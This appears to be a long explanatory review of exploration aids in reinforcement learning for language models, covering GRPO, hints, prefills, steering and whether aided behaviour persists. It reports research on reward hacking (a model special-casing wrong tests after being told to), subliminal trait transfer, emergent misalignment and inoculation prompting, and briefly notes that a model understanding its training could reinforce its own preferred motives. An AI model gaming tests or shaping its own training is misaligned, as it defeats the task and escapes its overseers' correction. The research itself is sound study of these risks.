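# Exploration aids in reinforcement learning: does the trained model keep the disposition the aid produced?

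## Why rare behaviours need help in training, and five ways to supply it

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scorer rates the result, and the training procedure makes highly rated actions more likely. After a large language model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to improve its mathematical reasoning, programming and use of software tools. This method can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so if a model never reaches a correct proof, the scorer has none to reward.

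Trainers get round the limit with exploration aids. An exploration aid is anything they add during training so that the model produces a behaviour it would rarely produce alone, such as a hint in the question or the opening lines of a good answer. Some call it a crutch. When training ends the aid goes, and what is left is the unaided policy, meaning the trained model as it acts without the aid. ("Policy" is the field's word for whatever turns a situation into an action, here the model itself.)

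It is unclear what that model has learned. If a hint helps a model solve an equation in training, the model may get better at mathematics, or it may do well only when given hints. The same doubt applies to conduct. If an instruction to cheat leads a model to cheat in training, and the cheating earns reward, the trained model may or may not cheat without the instruction.

### One step of training, and how it stalls

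When a model trains on a maths problem, it writes several answers, called rollouts, drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities. A program checks the final answers and gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the tokens in the right answers become slightly more probable and those in the wrong answers slightly less, and moves on to the next problem. Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* that the model gets direct learning signals only from responses that turn up in its samples.

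Most of the work on exploration aids uses a method called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores each response against the average of a group of responses to the same task. The resulting number is the response's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one response out of eight is right. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the right response gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. The procedure multiplies each response's update by its advantage, so it raises the probability of the right response much more strongly than it lowers the probability of each wrong one.

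Now suppose all eight fail. Every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing. The same happens when all eight succeed, but there the loss is small, since the model can already do the task. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the problems which matter most for extending a model's reasoning are often the ones that give no signal. They also give the formula for how often a group is mixed. If each response succeeds with probability p and the group has G members, the chance of at least one success and at least one failure is

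1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

At a success rate of 0.1%, about 0.8% of groups of eight, or one in 125, contain a success. The model learns nothing from the computing used on the other 124. With an aid that raises the success rate to 30%, about 94% of groups contain both successes and failures, so the same number of samples yields more than a hundred times as many informative groups.

An aid can also be too strong. At a success rate of 99%, only about 8% of groups are mixed, because in nearly all the others every response is right. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, guard against this by giving the model the hint for all but one of the responses in a group.

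At a success rate of 0.1%, a model needs nearly 700 attempts to have an even chance of one success, so modest increases in sampling do little. In *P^2O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with six, eight and then twelve responses per problem. Its average scores over six maths benchmarks were 54.8%, 54.9% and 54.7% respectively.

The stall is also visible when ordinary reinforcement learning works. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) analysed the gains of five models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. At every size, most of the newly solved problems were ones the untrained model could already solve in at least one of sixteen tries. Training mainly made the models more reliable on these problems, though every model also learned to solve some that had been out of reach.

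### Five aids

A prefill, or prefix, is opening text that the trainer supplies and the model continues. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the first part of a correct solution to a hard problem and lets it finish. The success rate stays near zero until the prefix is long enough to include the step that reveals the strategy, then jumps. The method masks the supplied tokens, meaning it trains only on what the model adds. *ADHint* (2025) also trains on the supplied tokens.

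Models can sometimes detect that they did not write a prefill, which may affect what they learn from it. In a study published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected prefills that went against its preferences in 9–35% of cases, with no false positives. Models also often drifted back towards their baseline behaviour after the prefill. A prefill that supplies the first few sentences of a behaviour may therefore fail to produce the rest.

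A hint is information added to the task, such as a concept or a partial solution. Xia and colleagues give two examples for a model stuck on an equation. One hint tells the model to factor the left-hand side, a method it might have tried without help. The other states that x² − 5x + 6 equals (x − 2)(x − 3), which does the decisive part of the work for it. Chen and colleagues sorted hints by how much they reveal, in increasing order: an abstract cue, the first quarter of a worked solution, a full explanation, and the answer itself. They found that the more a hint revealed, the worse the trained model did.

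A hint's length is also a poor measure of its strength. *KnowRL* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy jumps once the hint includes a short key segment, and that further text adds little.

Many of these methods give the model a hint only after it has failed without one. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first runs a small probe group and turns hints on only if every response earns the same reward. Nath and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models on maths benchmarks without hints. The model trained with hints only after total failure averaged 51.0%, compared with 41.0% for the one trained with hints on every problem and 49.3% for plain GRPO. A model that always trains with hints evidently gets too little practice at solving problems without them.

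Guided decoding influences the choice of each token. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, defines it as a search for the next token that scores highest under a guidance function. In *When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the guidance comes from a teacher model given an expert solution. At each step, the method keeps only the tokens that are likely under both the teacher and the student (the model in training), then samples one in proportion to the student's probabilities.

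Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 60% to "expand", 30% to "factor" and 10% to "substitute", and the teacher's list contains only the last two. The student then samples "factor" with probability 75% and "substitute" with probability 25%. The student is never given the expert solution, and it could have sampled every word without the teacher's list. The method applies only when every response in a group has failed, and it recovered a correct response in up to 80% of such groups.

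The fourth aid, a demonstration, is a complete response that the model being trained didn't write. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) fill a group of eight with seven attempts by the model and one solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. When the seven attempts fail, the demonstration has a high advantage and the model moves towards it. As the model's own attempts succeed more often, the demonstration's advantage shrinks. Demonstrations can also be used before reinforcement learning starts. *Behavior Injection* adds examples of exploratory and exploitative behaviour to an earlier round of supervised training, so that later rollouts are more informative.

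Activation steering changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers have found directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as confidence or wordiness, and adding a vector in one of these directions pushes the model's behaviour towards that trait. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to train several traits, including explaining things at an expert level. A teacher model rewrites the model's answers in expert and elementary versions, 200 pairs in all, and the average difference in activations between the versions gives the vector. During training, each response in a group gets a different steering strength, for instance −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, and is rewarded for correctness, plus a bonus proportional to that strength. Zeng and colleagues build their vectors from differences between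 the model's correct and incorrect answers to the same problem, and don't assume that the directions have a meaning a person could name.

### From game players to distilled prompts

The idea of learning from demonstrations first is older than language models. AlphaGo, the program that beat a top human player at Go, learned from experts' moves before it learned from reinforcement, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Hester and colleagues did something similar for Atari games in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), using a small amount of human play. Over the first million steps, their agent beat a pure reinforcement learner in 41 of 42 games, and the pure learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. In 14 of the games, their agent outperformed the best demonstration it had seen.

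Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used no imitation to train an agent on a game whose rewards are so far apart that random play almost never finds them. The agent began every episode from a state taken from one recorded game and was trained only to maximize its score from there. It eventually reached 74,500 points, a record at the time. Salimans and Chen also showed, in a toy version of the problem, that the running time of standard methods grows exponentially with the number of states between rewards, and that starting from demonstration states reduces this to quadratic growth. A prefill does much the same for a language model by starting it partway through a good response.

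A separate line of work began with long prompts, which can make a model behave well but take up space and computing every time they are used. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation, in which one generates outputs with an instruction and trains on them without it, so that the model follows the instruction unprompted. Their prompt contained fourteen conversations with a model assistant, according to the review in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses the same method and describes its steps, which are to run a 52-billion-parameter model with the prompt, record its 50 most probable tokens at each position, and then train models to match those probabilities.

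Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, used the same model as teacher and student but gave each a different prompt. In one of their set-ups, the teacher works step by step on a scratch-pad, and the student, which sees only the task, learns to give the final answer directly. This training doesn't require the student to reach the answer by the same reasoning as the teacher.

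### The prompt for sampling and the prompt for the update

The model produces a response y to a task x with the help of an aid c. The prompt and other conditions under which it generates y are called the sampling context. The update happens under a training context, which can be different. If the trainer keeps the aid, the update raises log p(y|x,c), the log probability of the response given the task and the aid. If the trainer removes the aid first, the update raises log p(y|x), the log probability of the same response given the task alone.

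Whether the update conditions on the aid makes a large difference. Updating on log p(y|x,c) teaches the model what to do when the aid is present, and any improvement without the aid has to come from generalization. Updating on log p(y|x) directly trains the model to behave without the aid as it behaved with it, which is context distillation with a reward added.

Lu and colleagues searched for instructions that got Qwen3-4B to solve problems it nearly always failed, then trained it on the results, either removing the instruction before the update or leaving it in. With the instruction removed, the model averaged 65.2% on six maths benchmarks. With it left in, the average was 55.6%, worse than the 60.5% from plain GRPO with no aid. They attributed the lower score to the model having come to depend on the instruction.

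That result comes from one small model and one training set, and it does not hold in every case. Xia and colleagues keep the hint in both contexts, describe this as a principle that several hint methods share, and still report gains over GRPO when tested without hints. Keeping the hint makes the response on-policy, which means that it comes from the model in training under the same conditions as the update. Removing the hint for the update makes the response off-policy, even though the same model wrote it. In contrast, *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) computes the update on the original question so that the model does not come to rely on hints in its input.

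Usual practice depends on the aid:

| Aid | Does it stay in the training context? | Does the update train on supplied tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Yes, the model learns to continue from it | Setlur and colleagues mask them; *ADHint* trains on them |
| Hint | Practice is split: Xia and colleagues keep it, Nath and colleagues and Lu and colleagues drop it | No, the hint is part of the prompt |
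| Guided decoding | Usually no: Wang and colleagues update on the bare task | No outside text; the update trains on the tokens the model chose from the filtered list |
| Demonstration | No, the prompt holds only the task | Yes, the supplied tokens are the whole response |
| Activation steering | No, the update applies to the unsteered model | No outside text; the update trains on the model's own steered tokens |

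*GrammarRL* (2026) is an exception among guided decoding methods because its grammar restricts the model's output in use as well as during training, so the model is never used without the aid.

### Importance weighting

Dropping the aid from the training context can make the update overcount responses that the aid made more likely. For example, a successful response might have a probability of 0.1% without the aid and 30% with it, so sampling with the aid produces it 300 times as often. If every sample counts in full, the update is computed as if the model gave that response 30% of the time without the aid, when the true rate is 0.1%.

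Importance weighting corrects for this. It multiplies each response's contribution by

p(y|x) / p(y|x,c) = 0.001 / 0.3 = 1/300

With the aid, the response appears 30% of the time at a weight of 1/300, and 0.3 × 1/300 = 0.001. Without the aid, it would appear 0.1% of the time at full weight, which is also 0.001. For a given advantage, the weight restores the unaided gradient (the direction and size of the update) on average. Training is steadier because many small updates replace one large update per thousand attempts. But the average update is no stronger than in unaided training, which is probably part of the reason so many methods weaken the correction or leave it out. Leaving it out pulls the model towards its aided behaviour, about 300 times harder in this example.

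Several hint methods include the weight. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025), *Beacon* (2026) and Nath and colleagues all divide by the probability that the old model gave the response with the hint in view. When Nath and colleagues instead divided by the old model's probability without the hint, training became unstable. GRPO normally clips the ratio so that no single update can change the model too much. With clipping on, their training diverged after about 50 steps even when the divisor included the hint, so they removed the clipping.

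Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of ratio that failed for Nath and colleagues. It compares the new unsteered model with the old unsteered model and doesn't account for steering, but they report better results with it than with the alternatives they tried. This may be because small doses of steering shift the probabilities much less than a good hint does. Zeng and colleagues do correct for steering, and they cap the weight. The cap prevents rare tokens from getting an enormous weight but leaves small weights unchanged.

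Lu and colleagues omit the weight and instead discard tokens whose probability changes too much between the two prompts. Without that filter, one of their runs kept pace for most of training and then collapsed.

Demonstrations raise a different problem, because the trainer often does not know how probable the response was for whoever wrote it. Yan and colleagues set that probability to 1. The ratio then reduces to the model's own probability for each token, so it is no longer a true importance weight. The tokens the model gives the lowest probability count least, although they may be the ones most worth learning. To compensate, Yan and colleagues use a function that gives unlikely tokens more weight. By their formula, a token to which the model gives 1% probability counts for about 0.08 instead of 0.01.

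Even methods that correct with importance weights may still pull the model a good way towards its aided behaviour. Nath, Zeng and Wang and their colleagues all compute the weight token by token. If a ratio of 1/300 is spread evenly over a response of 500 tokens, each token's ratio is about 0.99, so each token keeps almost its full influence on training. A weight on the whole response would have cut that influence 300-fold. If the difference is concentrated in one or two decisive tokens, the weights reduce the influence of those tokens by nearly the full factor and leave the rest of the response unchanged.

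### What it would take to show that a disposition survived

A disposition is a tendency to act and reason in a certain way across situations. A model trained with the factoring hint might have learned the solution to that one equation, how to factor quadratics, or to look for structure before it starts calculating. Only the last of these is much of a disposition.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* distinguishes what a model does in training from why it does it, and argues that the reward signal does little to determine why. Two models whose programs pass the same tests earn the same reward, even if one was trying to fix the bug and the other was trying to satisfy the tests. The models behave differently only later, when the tests are wrong.

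Researchers have four ways to find out what a model has kept. The simplest is to remove the aid and see whether the behaviour persists. Nearly all of them do this, because the model will also be used without the aid. A good score shows that the behaviour does not need the aid, but not whether the model has learned a disposition or a set of separate acts.

A low score on the task without the aid is also ambiguous. The model may not have learned the behaviour, or it may have learned it but show it only when some pattern from training is present. The post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that any fixed pattern in training can have this effect, whether or not it is relevant to the behaviour. Testing the model again with a reminder of the aid, such as a paraphrase, a fragment or an incidental phrase from the training prompt, can therefore bring back behaviour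 that seemed to be gone.

Testing a model on tasks unlike those it trained on shows how broadly its gains apply. Yan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and tested it on general science and knowledge questions, where it beat earlier reinforcement learning methods by more than six points on average. Memorized solutions can't easily explain that gain. But these tests measure accuracy, and a model can be accurate in many different ways.

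To learn whether the trained model kept the disposition the aid produced, someone has to compare its strategy and reasoning with those seen under the aid. This check takes the most work and tests disposition most directly. It can also change the conclusion drawn from the scores, since a model may do well without the aid by using a strategy the aid never suggested.

There are three views about what such tests will find. The first is that the trained model keeps the disposition the aid produced, because training strengthens the whole aided response, including its reasoning and apparent motives. The second is that the behaviour stays tied to the aid, so the model shows it when the aid or something similar is present and otherwise acts much as before. Inoculation prompting uses this effect by asking for an unwanted behaviour during training so that it appears less when nobody asks for it. The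 third is that the aid only brings the model to where it can earn reward, and training then favours whatever strategy earns the most. Setlur and colleagues often saw the learned strategy differ from the one in the prefix.

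## The view that the trained model takes on the disposition the aid produced

The score usually depends only on the end of a response, but the update that follows changes the probability of every token in it. GRPO, for example, gives every token in a response the same advantage, whether it belongs to the reasoning or the answer. If an aid changed how the model reasoned, rewarding the answer also strengthens the changed reasoning. On the first view, this is how the model keeps the disposition after the aid is removed.

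Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has defended a general version of this idea since 2022. Turner compares reward to a chisel that carves into a model whatever computations led to the reward. This differs from the more common view that a good enough reward lets through only good behaviour. If Turner is right, even a perfect reward does not guarantee a good model, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and training will strengthen both. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) by training a model only on honest answers that it had written under an instruction to cheat.

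### Honest solutions that increased cheating

The tasks were short programming problems, each shown with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem asks for the smallest of three numbers, and a test expects the answer 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test, so a program can pass only by special-casing, which means recognizing that input and returning the wrong answer. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The term has several meanings, and *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a later post, notes that in this experiment a reward hacker is just a model that hardcodes its solutions to pass incorrect tests.

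Azarbal and colleagues sampled solutions from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the task), they told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. GPT-4o-mini hacked in 28% of its responses. The researchers drew ten responses per problem and picked an honest one whenever there was one. They used a language model to judge which responses were hacks, then inspected the data by hand. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning that preceded it.

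They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these solutions with the system prompt left in the training context, and another with the prompt removed, as in context distillation. They then tested both models on new problems of the same kind.

The model trained with the prompt in place hacked less than before, as one would expect after training on honest solutions. The model trained without the prompt hacked significantly more than before, and nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the prompt in place. That last comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because a model trained on hacks with an instruction to hack may mostly learn to follow the instruction. The increase over the model's own starting rate is better evidence.

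Azarbal and colleagues attribute the rise to the reasoning the model wrote before its answers. Half of the 146 reasoning traces mention the test cases, 32% state an intention to pass the tests, and 20% point out that a test is wrong. In the smallest-number problem, the model noticed the mistake in the test, considered adding a condition to work around it, and then wrote an ordinary correct program. The judge was right to accept the program, but training on the response also reinforced the idea of working around the test.

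It is still odd that honest solutions produce more hacking, since a model that imitated them perfectly would never hack. A plausible explanation, raised in the discussion of the post, is that training changes the model's reasoning faster than its answers, because its habits of reasoning are weaker, and that the model tends to act in line with its reasoning.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model plans to pass the tests in 10% of its responses and hacks in half of those, for a hack rate of 5%. Training raises the share of responses with such plans to 32%, matching the training data, and lowers the chance that a plan leads to a hack to 30%. The model's hack rate nearly doubles, to 9.6%. If the model instead starts out planning to pass the tests in 80% of its responses and hacking in half of those, the same training cuts its hack rate from 40% to 9.6%.

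The results on other models fit this pattern. Azarbal and colleagues trained several OpenAI models on the solutions that GPT-4o-mini had written. With the prompt removed, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked at high rates before training. So the effect depends on the starting rate, and honest solutions written under a bad instruction can still improve a model whose behavior is worse than that in the data. The results also suggest that with longer training, hacking would eventually fall in GPT-4o-mini too, as fewer plans ended in a hack, which would make the rise temporary.

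In every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the run that kept the prompt gave the model practice at ignoring an instruction to hack, which probably lowered its hack rate further. A better baseline would be a model trained on honest solutions, with a neutral prompt used for both sampling and training.

### Written reasoning and internal computation

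Turner saw the result as support for the idea that reward reinforces the computations behind an act. A commenter on the post replied that the claim that training on a successful response strengthens the reasoning written in it should be separated from the claim that training strengthens the internal computation that produced the response.

The claim about written reasoning follows almost directly from how the update works, since the update raises the probability of text that includes the reasoning. The claim about internal computation does not, because the update changes the weights in whatever way most easily makes that text more likely, and the resulting computation may differ from the one that originally produced it.

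GPT-4o-mini wrote about passing the tests because it was instructed to pass them. Once the researchers removed the instruction, something else had to lead the model to produce the same words. It might have learned to assume that users want their tests passed, to check the tests before writing any code, or just to use certain phrases. The rise in hacking makes the last possibility unlikely, since learning phrases alone would not change the programs. Azarbal and colleagues measured what the models wrote and how often they hacked, but did not examine their activations, so the experiment tests the claim about written reasoning.

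The distinction matters for any aid that works by instruction. A developer might prompt a model to reason carefully and then train on the results without the prompt. If training strengthens only the written reasoning, the model will produce careful-looking text and be careful to the extent that its answers depend on that text. If training also strengthens the computation, the model should be careful even when it answers without writing any reasoning.

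### Subliminal learning as a rival explanation

The talk about tests might also have contributed little to the result. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection with that trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, write sequences of numbers. They filtered out references to the trait, but a student model trained on the numbers still acquired it. The AI developer Anthropic warned in its July 2025 account of this work that training on reasoning from a reward-hacking model might pass on the hacking even if the reasoning looked harmless.

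GPT-4o-mini was both teacher and student in the main perfect-labels experiment, and the teacher had been instructed to hack. Even the solutions that never mention a test could therefore have carried traces of that instruction.

Azarbal and colleagues used the other base models to check whether the effect was subliminal. The original work had found subliminal learning mainly when teacher and student were the same model, so a purely subliminal effect should have disappeared in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so they concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, however, so it may have been partly subliminal. Azarbal later predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models, which implies that the subliminal part is larger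 when teacher and student are the same model.

Later studies make the check less decisive. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two students trained on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model (made by Alibaba) that had been told to love cats. The student built on Qwen named the cat as its favourite animal in 57–80% of answers. The student built on Llama, Meta's model, did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a skill did not transfer to a different model. A teacher good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and training on those answers raised the letter-counting score of a student built on the same model by 16.8 percentage points. A student built on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training.

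Ordinary prose seems to carry hidden influence between models better than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes how a favourable view of New York City or Ronald Reagan passed from one model family to another through normal-looking text. The 146 solutions contain a lot of prose, and all the models in the perfect-labels experiment came from one developer, so the effect on GPT-4o no longer rules out a hidden signal. The open talk of passing tests is still the simpler explanation for that model, but nobody can yet say how much the talk and any hidden signal each contributed.

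For exploration aids, the rival explanation, subliminal learning, also supports the view that the trained model takes on the aid's disposition. Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student are the same model, as they are when a model trains on its own aided responses. If it occurs in this setting, the trained model can pick up the disposition even when a developer has removed every visible sign of it from the data.

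### What the student copies

Research on subliminal learning also provides the most direct evidence about internal computation. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how a system prompt such as "You love cats" changes a model's activations. The average difference between the activations under that prompt and under a neutral one is a vector of the kind used in activation steering. They then trained a student on numbers generated by the prompted teacher. The student's activations under a neutral prompt had shifted in nearly the same direction as this vector.

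When they also removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. When they used the vector instead of the prompt, the numbers did transmit the preference. Resetting the trained student's activations along the direction it had learned removed more than half of the trait. In these cases, training without the prompt recreated much of the internal state that the prompt had induced, as the claim about internal computation predicts.

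This may not extend to the aids that developers use. Blank and colleagues found that students did not pick up a trait when no single vector could reproduce the prompt's effect well. On the Qwen model, prompts to love frogs, giraffes, rabbits or raccoons all failed to pass on the trait. A worked hint about a particular equation is probably even less like a general fondness for cats, because its effect depends on the problem. An instruction to pass the tests at any cost is closer to a general attitude, so it is a better candidate for transfer.

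Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. In experiments on three open models, Blank and colleagues found it with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also reports no subliminal learning when all the weights are trained, and finds that the effect is strongest with an intermediate number of added weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell which method it uses for GPT-4o-mini.

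Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often depends on incidental details of the training prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the standard system prompt used in training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% baseline. When they switched off the added weights at the word "Qwen" in that prompt, the effect mostly disappeared. A preference this easy to switch off is hardly a disposition in the full sense, even though the model shows it without the original instruction to love wolves. Azarbal and colleagues tested on the same kind of task they trained on, so their result could also depend on context.

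Even a robust effect might not show that the model acquired a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when the teacher favours something, researchers can't tell whether the student acquired the preference or only the concept. A model that keeps naming owls may prefer owls or may just activate the concept more often. Similarly, the hacking in GPT-4o-mini could come from a stronger aim to pass tests or from more frequent activation of the concept of tests.

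### Objections to the perfect-labels experiment

Some readers suspected that the labels contained errors, because a language model had assigned them. Azarbal and colleagues had searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", examined those responses more closely, and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. Mislabelled hacks are therefore an unlikely explanation of the effect.

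Another objection was that filtering selects for problems that are hard to hack. On such problems, talking about a hack may be as close to hacking as the model can get, so the filter could favour the most hack-minded responses available. Drawing ten responses per problem reduces this bias. Even if the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the ten responses is an honest solution. Some bias remains because the problems with the highest hack rates still drop out more often.

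Readers also found the result less surprising once they saw how suspicious some of the reasoning was. Of ten traces that Azarbal and colleagues drew at random, two were clearly suspicious, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. This objection bears more on how alarming the result is than on whether it supports the first view, which predicts that reasoning about hacks will lead to hacks. But filtering the traces by their reasoning might have prevented much of the damage.

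The most useful missing experiment is to train on the 146 programs with the reasoning deleted. If hacking still rose, the programs themselves would have to carry a subliminal signal; otherwise, the written reasoning would be the likely cause. Two commenters guessed that the effect would mostly vanish, and Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable. It would not fully settle the question, because Azarbal noted elsewhere that much of any subliminal signal may be in the reasoning, and deleting the reasoning would remove that part of the signal too.

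The nearest comparison is in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which studies inoculation prompting. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on responses from a Qwen model, either with the full reasoning or with the reasoning removed and only the final answers kept. When the trained models were shown the inoculation prompt again, their rate of general misbehavior was 3.1% after training with the reasoning and 6.3% after training on the answers alone, compared with 18.4% for a baseline trained on responses written without reasoning. Including the reasoning did affect how the model generalized, but here it made the model better behaved. The difference between 6.3% and 18.4% also shows that answers can have different effects depending on whether reasoning preceded them, even when the student never sees that reasoning. Because the teacher and student were different models, these results are only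 weak evidence about a model training on its own aided responses.

A more serious limit for exploration aids is that Azarbal and colleagues used supervised training on a filtered set. They discarded the hacks, whereas GRPO would have trained against them. Suppose four out of eight responses talk about passing the tests, and two of those four hack. Filtering leaves six honest responses, two of which talk about the tests. If the unaided model talks about the tests less than a third of the time, training on these six will make such talk more common.

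GRPO would push the other way on the same group. With a reward of 1 for honesty and 0 for hacking, each honest response gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each hack about −1.73. The four responses that talk about tests have a total advantage of about −2.3, so GRPO would make such talk less likely. If all eight responses had shared a habit from the aid, the pushes on it would roughly cancel, because the advantages in a group sum to zero.

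The first view therefore needs a qualification for GRPO, which strengthens the disposition an aid produces if that disposition correlates with success within the group. This happens when the disposition helps solve the task, or when the group mixes aided successes with unaided failures, such as one expert demonstration and seven failed attempts. The disposition may not get stronger when every response has the same aid and the disposition doesn't affect the score.

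Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this coding task and its multiple-choice version. They also say the mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

### From reasoning to motives

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* presents the strongest version of this view. It defines a motivation as a high-level feature inside the model that describes the writer more than the situation and affects how behaviour carries over to new situations. Since the reward does little to determine a model's motivations, the essay proposes that developers influence which motivation is active while the model explores. A model that stumbles on a hack while trying to help in a confusing environment would then learn something different from one that believes it has found an exploit.

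If changing the model's motive works, it has a practical advantage over blocking bad actions. Training pushes a model that can't reach a high reward to get round whatever is blocking it. Changing the motive leaves the high reward within reach, so training creates less pressure to undo the change. But a model that understood its own training could use the same method. It could produce high-scoring responses that express the motives it prefers, and the reward would strengthen those motives.

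The essay lists the perfect-labels result as a sign that training reinforces the motivational context of an act, but calls the evidence as a whole "suggestive rather than decisive". None of the results it cites separates the effect of motives from the effect of actions. The essay also says that a model could learn to rationalize, giving good reasons for behaviour that has another cause.

That worry applies to the perfect-labels data. In 32% of the traces, the model wrote that it intended to pass the tests, and the later hacking shows that such statements can influence what it does. Neither finding shows that the stated intention was the model's actual motive. A sharper test would train two models on identical programs with different stated reasons, satisfying the tests for one model and meeting the user's need for the other, and then give both models tasks where the two reasons call for different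 programs.

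## The view that the behaviour stays tied to the aid

Azarbal and colleagues produced the extra hacking by removing the instruction to cheat before the update. The rival view is about training that leaves the aid in place. An update changes a model only to the extent that the training response differs from what the model would have written anyway. If an instruction already makes the model 90% likely to cheat, training on a cheating response written under that instruction changes the model very little. On this view, the easiest change is for the model to follow the instruction slightly more closely, which does not affect how it acts without the instruction.

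This is a problem for a trainer who wants the behaviour to outlast the aid, but it helps one who wants to remove the behaviour. Two groups tested this second use in October 2025. When they learned they were working on the same idea, they agreed to call it inoculation prompting.

### Spanish in capital letters

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, took a set of school maths problems and rewrote every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally learns to do both. When they trained GPT-4.1 with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example and tested it without that instruction, it answered in English, often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

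They repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the test prompt "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise." The model inoculated against Spanish gave English answers in capitals 75% of the time, and the one inoculated against capitals gave ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. Removing "Be concise" lowered the first figure to 35% and raised the second to 100%. So even here the result depended on incidental wording in the test prompt.

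Tan and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly more broadly. GPT-4.1 develops it after training on insecure code, on simple reward hacks, or even on odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour when the models were tested without that sentence. They still wrote insecure code, hacked and professed odd tastes, so what failed to carry over was the general malice the prompt had described.

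A prompt telling the model that its code often contains a subtle error reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, while a nearly identical prompt saying that users often ask for code did not. In another test, using the name Alice in training kept German from spreading to Bob only if the model already associated Alice with German. The researchers first taught Qwen to speak German as Alice and Spanish as Bob. They then trained it on German answers headed "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same training made it speak German as Bob.

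Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four kinds of flawed training data on small open models:

- programs that hardcode the answer to a visible test
- restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance goes with a high rating
- maths answers that always agree with the user
- Reddit replies that are persuasive but abusive

In each case, asking for the flaw during training reduced it at test time and preserved most of the wanted skill. In the programming case, every training example was a hack, yet with two of the four prompts the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. Wichers and colleagues think the model learned syntax and the answer format from the hacks without learning to hack.

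### The gap between the prompt and the data

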